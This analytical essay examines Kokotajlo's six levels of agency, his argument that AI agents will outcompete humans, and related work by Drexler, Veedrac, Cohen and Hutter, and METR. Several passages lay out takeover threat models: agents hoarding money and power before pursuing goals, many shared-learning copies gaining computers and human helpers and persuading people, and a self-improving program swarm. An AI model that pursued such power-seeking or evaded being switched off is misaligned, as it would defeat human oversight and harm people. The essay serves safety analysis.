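Current AI agents are mostly language models connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Kokotajlo's levels fit them awkwardly because several kinds of training shape each one.

The first is text prediction, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. This resembles Level 3 in drawing on other people's experience, but a Level 3 imitator picks out those who succeeded, while a text predictor has to predict the failures too. If nine out of ten posts on a foraging forum recommend a poisonous berry, a perfect predictor will usually continue the discussion with another bad recommendation, whereas a Level 3 forager would follow whoever stayed healthy.

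In other ways text prediction goes beyond Level 3. Predicting the results section of a report from its methods requires some knowledge of how the experiment would turn out, which is the kind of knowledge a planner needs. Human writing also contains many explanations of how to think about problems, so a model can learn ways of thinking from others, as at Level 6, before it has ever acted.

Developers then use reinforcement learning, which resembles Level 2 because the model comes to repeat what scored well. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reward also strengthens the ways of reasoning that led to good answers, which is closer to Level 5. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a language model that came to correct itself partway through its reasoning after being trained mainly in this way.

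Reasoning before acting can count as Level 4 if the model predicts the results of several options and its choice depends on the comparison. Some systems are designed to do this. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes one, SimuRA, which tries out candidate actions in a world model made from a language model before acting. More commonly, according to the same paper, an agent has only pieces of a world model, spread across its prompts, weights, tools and surrounding code.

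An experiment by Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, counts against the idea that capable agents will readily plan whenever they can. They let nine models that handle both images and text test actions in a simulator before taking them. In the four tasks that involved acting, including Sokoban, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment. Some models used it in fewer than 1% of cases. In those four tasks, most models did worse on average when they had the simulator, although the GPT-5 family was an exception. Within the GPT family, the larger models used it less than the smaller ones.

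The experiment is limited as evidence about planning because a model that predicts well internally has less need of a simulator, and because GPT-5, the strongest model tested, is no longer close to the best available. Still, GPT-5 is unlikely to have been planning well in Sokoban, since it solved only 6% of the puzzles without the simulator. Qian and colleagues trace most of the trouble to deciding when to simulate, interpreting the result and acting on it. Deciding when to simulate is the problem Kokotajlo assigned to Level 5, so these agents had access to a perfect world model but lacked the skill he placed one level higher.

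Other AI systems acquired their abilities in yet another order. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that AlphaZero searched through possible moves using a perfect simulator of the rules, and that its successor MuZero searched using a model it had learned. Their designers built in the search, so both programs could plan before they had learned to play well, and learning then improved the search. The Sokoban network went from learning by reward to planning without learning by imitation. Language models learned first by something like imitation and then from reward, the reverse of Kokotajlo's Levels 2 and 3. If selection does tend to produce planners, they don't have to pass through the levels in order.

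## From planners to AI risk: the argument and its premises

Kokotajlo's closing post, *Why agents are powerful*, uses the ranking to argue that AI agents will outcompete everything else. He wrote it as answers to a list of questions, but the argument comes down to four premises:

1. Selecting AI systems for power and generality produces agents, unless people also select against agency.
2. For most goals that are hard enough, the best strategy is to accumulate knowledge, money and power first and turn to the goal later.
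3. AI agents will eventually outcompete humans who use AI tools, because the agents can use the tools too.
4. Small advantages in accumulating resources compound, so the best accumulator ends up dominant.

Kokotajlo concludes that even mildly superhuman AI agents would be powerful enough to take over the world "if they wanted to". Whether they would want to is a separate question. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* sets out Carlsmith's longer argument, which also requires that it be much harder to build agents that never seek power in unintended ways than to build superficially attractive agents that do. Kokotajlo's post mainly supports a different step, that people will have strong incentives to build agents. According to Kokotajlo, Carlsmith gave this step a 20% chance of failing.

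### Agents by default

The Sokoban network that learned to plan shows that selecting for performance can produce a planner, at least in a game where players do badly if they don't look ahead. But some systems might become powerful without becoming agents. A model trained only to answer questions might learn to answer ones that no human can and still have no goals, just as the human visual system does sophisticated work without having any. However, an AI system is usually worth more if it can work out for itself how to do a job, so companies have a reason to prefer training methods that produce agents.

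The exception for selecting against agency matters because people might choose to do so. Boddy and Joseph want to limit the agency of AI systems as well as measure it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) also treats autonomy as something designers can choose separately from capability. Its five levels depend on the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A designer could therefore build a very capable agent that still waits for a person's approval.

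Neither proposal shows that restricted systems would keep up with unrestricted ones. Kokotajlo acknowledged in a comment that rules could change the outcome, for instance by letting humans use the best tools while denying them to AI agents. But somebody would have to enforce such rules, and his premise is about what happens without enforcement.

### Accumulate first, deliver later

Kokotajlo compares agents to vehicles to explain why they accumulate resources. A conveyor belt, a vacuum pipe or a row of cranes can move goods, but a vehicle is better for a very wide range of journeys. Its cargo sits in a compartment, and the rest of the vehicle can work in mostly the same way whatever the cargo is, until it arrives. He thinks an agent can best achieve a difficult goal in a similar way, by storing the goal somewhere safe, spending most of its time gathering data, money and power, and "unloading"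 the goal near the end. If he is right, agents with very different goals would behave alike most of the time, so it would be hard to tell from their behaviour which ones to worry about.

A hypothetical workshop illustrates when this strategy is worthwhile. Each day it can either make 10 boxes of paperclips or improve its machines, which raises its daily output by 20%. With three days until the deadline, it should make paperclips every day, for a total of 30 boxes, because one day of improvements and two of production would yield only 24. Improving the machines increases total output only if the deadline is more than six days away. With 30 days, it should spend the first 24 improving the machines and the last six making paperclips, which yields about 4,770 boxes instead of 300.

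*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* discusses one of the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's counterexamples, which relies on a short deadline. An agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or develop advanced technology would only delay the milk. But such goals may be hard to specify safely. An agent told to deliver the milk in as few ticks of your watch as possible might start by destroying the watch.

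Kokotajlo's premise covers only "sufficiently challenging" goals, so the milk errand doesn't contradict it. But many jobs people want done have deadlines and budgets, and the premise gives no reason to expect an agent doing such a job to gather power.

A commenter on the post suggested that Drexler and Kokotajlo may not disagree, because Drexler wants to avoid only agents whose goals cover large parts of space and time, not every resource-gathering loop. Kokotajlo asked whether an agent that wanted paperclips only in our world wouldn't still take over the Earth. The commenter agreed that it would, but considered this a broad goal because it covers an unbounded amount of our world. They still disagreed about an agent that cares only about a distant part of the multiverse, which Kokotajlo thought might take over anyway. They didn't discuss ordinary goals, such as finishing this month's accounts,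 where Drexler's approach looks strongest.

Accumulating power may not require a planner either, as the objection to P₂B about a complete table of right actions suggested. Humanity is a more realistic example. People spread across the planet by making slightly better tools or exploring slightly further, though no one had a plan spanning centuries. Kokotajlo's looser definition of an agent allows for such cases, but a safety test that checks only for planning could miss a system that is accumulating power.

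### What a person adds

Kokotajlo expected AI tools to improve along with AI agents, so he had to explain why people with tools couldn't always stay one step ahead of the agents. He answers that agents can use the same tools, and he returns to his vehicle comparison to consider what the person contributes. The rider of a dirt bike helps steer it by shifting their weight, but a passenger in a more powerful machine only adds weight. He expects AI eventually to do whatever the human in the loop does, but faster and better.

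The biggest influence on Kokotajlo's view was *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen. Gwern argues that an agent has an economic advantage because it doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each action. He also argues that agents will be better at learning and reasoning, since a system that can choose actions can also choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which outside resources to consult. This resembles Kokotajlo's Level 5, where a creature learns how to think.

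Drexler's alternative is a world of AI services, in which superhuman ability comes from many narrow systems, each doing a particular task. His work also inspired a proposal to divide agency into four components: goals, planning ability, awareness of the situation and the means to act. These often come from different sources. Someone who consults a coach, for example, supplies the goal and carries out the plan, while the coach helps to draw it up. An AI system could make plans for people in the same way, without having goals of its own. But training a strong general planner might accidentally give it goals, and components developed separately may work together less well than ones developed together.

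A collection of services could also act as an agent. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* points out that companies and states act as agents even though their parts compete with one another, and concludes that whether a collection does so depends on how people organise its parts. Under Kokotajlo's definition, a set of services that planned, made money and used the money to plan better would be an agent, even if no single service was one.

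In a comment, Kokotajlo used chess to illustrate what he expected. For a while, the best chess programs could beat any human but lost to the best humans working with programs. He had heard that the programs are now so good that a human who overrules one is probably wrong.

But a person can be worse than the AI on average and still be useful. Suppose an AI makes 95 good decisions out of 100, and a person overrules it in 10 cases. If the AI was right in seven of those cases and the person in four, the number of good decisions falls to 92. If the person is better at spotting the AI's mistakes, the AI might have been right in only five and the person in eight, so the number rises to 98. Premise 3 therefore requires AI to become better than people at noticing its own mistakes, or so fast that stopping to check does more harm than the mistakes do.

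### Measuring people and AI at work

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) recalls an earlier experiment in which AI tools made experienced software developers 20% slower in the first half of 2025. When the researchers, who work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, so many developers refused to work without AI that the results became unreliable. The refusals probably made the tools look less helpful than they were.

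METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by giving everyone an AI model. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training AI, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. So people work much faster with a better model, but this comparison can't show how much of the work still depends on them.

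METR also tests AI models on their own. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models are quickly improving at skills that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated the best recent test designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

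Tests of whole jobs support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

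None of these results compares an AI working alone with the same AI helped by a person, which would be the most direct test of premise 3. They suggest that people will stop being useful first in work where a computer can check the answer, and later where someone has to judge whether the work was worth doing. Kokotajlo said only that agents would win eventually, so the present weaknesses of agents don't refute his claim.

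Even if Kokotajlo is right, people need not lose. He thought a system with a human in the loop could stay competitive only if the human did not interfere. He called such a system a human-aligned agent because it still pursues the human's goals. He worried that unaligned agents might eventually outcompete aligned ones, as drones without cockpits might outcompete aircraft that carry a pilot. He hoped that people would never let competition become that fierce, and that aligned agents would prevent anyone from creating unaligned ones.

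### A slightly better fire

To explain why a small advantage might be enough, Kokotajlo imagines "Magefyre", which is slightly better than ordinary fire. It gives off more heat, its sparks fly farther and it burns more kinds of fuel. If a wizard starts a small Magefyre in a city that is already burning, Kokotajlo expects it to eventually burn more of the city than the ordinary fire does, unless the city burns down too soon or ordinary fire surrounds the Magefyre and uses up the fuel nearby. He draws the same lesson from the Omicron strain of COVID, which quickly overtook Delta although it started with far fewer hosts.

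Suppose a newcomer starts with a thousandth of an established rival's resources. The newcomer grows by 15% in each period and the rival by 10%. It catches up after t periods, when

1.15ᵗ = 1,000 × 1.10ᵗ, which gives t = ln 1,000 / ln(1.15 / 1.10) ≈ 155.

This assumes that the growth rates stay fixed, that neither side runs out of room and that nobody resists. The second assumption is very demanding, because after 155 periods the rival would be about 2.6 million times its original size. If the rival only had room to grow a thousandfold, growth would stop after about 72 periods, with the newcomer at 2.5% of the rival's size. Kokotajlo's exception about the city burning down too soon could therefore easily be the normal case when the advantage is small. But a newcomer with a large advantage, growing by 50% a period, would catch up after about 22 periods, when the rival was only about eight times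 its original size.

Growth rates may also change. Unlike ordinary fire, which can't learn to burn like Magefyre, companies and governments can copy a successful rival, buy its technology or try to shut it down.

Kokotajlo's example of a mildly superhuman agent needs 100 times as much computation per second as a human brain and 100 times as much experience to learn anything, and it can't process images or control a body. But the company that built it can run 100,000 copies, which share everything they learn. They soon know more about strategy and persuasion than any group of people opposing them, and use this knowledge to gain more computers and human helpers. The example depends heavily on what the copies can learn from shared experience, and on nobody switching them off while they are learning.

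AI is already helping to produce better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this was happening at the company that makes Claude. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The speedup estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

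This supports the idea that advantages in AI can compound. But it concerns a company whose staff decide what to build, so for now it is better evidence that one company could pull ahead of others than that AI agents could pull ahead of people.

### Danger without an agent

Veedrac, by contrast, argues that the focus on agents is slightly misplaced. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a user asks a language model with no wants or long-term plans for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it writes a short program that prompts the same model for ideas and for code to carry out each one, then runs the code. If the user ran the program, it could grow into a swarm of programs that improve one another and amount to a dangerous agent. Nobody trained the model to pursue this outcome. It produced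 the program because that was a very good answer to the user's question.

Veedrac argued that agency is mainly a way of using power, and that the power comes from optimisation. Being an agent doesn't make a dog dangerous, whereas a system that never acts might give an answer good enough to show people how to build something that kills everyone. One commenter objected that optimisation and agency aren't fully separate, since carrying out a plan usually requires more thinking along the way. Another pointed out that an extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood is highly optimised but harmless. Veedrac replied that it is harmless because the question leaves so little room for a surprising answer.

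If Veedrac is right, keeping AI systems as tools would not remove the danger, even if tools could compete with agents. But in Veedrac's example, the user reads the program and decides not to run it. The model does nothing to change the user's mind, while an agent whose goal was to have the program run might try to. So not building agents still gives some safety, as long as people read what their tools produce.

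Kokotajlo wrote that Yudkowsky would probably accuse him of missing the forest for the trees, because agents are only a special case of a broader class of dangerous systems. He thought this criticism was probably right, but decided to keep thinking about agents for the time being.

### Are imitators safe?

Some systems may be much safer than planners. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced AI trained to imitate humans would very probably not cause human extinction. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept its extinction if they had such control, so an AI that gained control and accepted extinction would be a very poor imitation of a human.

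Cohen and Hutter also answer the worry that a planner could develop inside the imitator. To predict people well, a system may have to decide what to pay attention to, and the part that decides this might start to pursue accurate predictions as a goal. It might then try to take over the world's resources to improve its predictions. They reply that an accurate prediction is quite a short-term goal, and that this part of the system would have no reason to think it could affect the outside world. Until the calculation finishes, its choices have visible effects only inside the calculation. A model of the world limited to those effects would be simpler and would fit its experience just as well.

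Their argument covers systems that imitate people faithfully. A Level 3 system instead copies only what worked, which is why Kokotajlo thinks it can resemble an agent. If it copied only people who had made fortunes, it would try to make a fortune. It would have no successful example of taking over the world to copy, which is somewhat reassuring. But 100,000 faithful imitations of ambitious people could work together in ways no single person can. Developers also usually train their language models further with rewards, so the models are no longer pure imitators.

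### How others have used the ranking

The six levels seem to have had very little influence. No work outside Kokotajlo's sequence appears to use them by name. In September 2025, the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site that carries the sequence, listed only the sequence's own introduction as mentioning *Why agents are powerful*. Kokotajlo hoped the theory would help readers understand what Yudkowsky and Veedrac had written about agency. He asked readers to tell him if it had, and said he would otherwise assume it hadn't.
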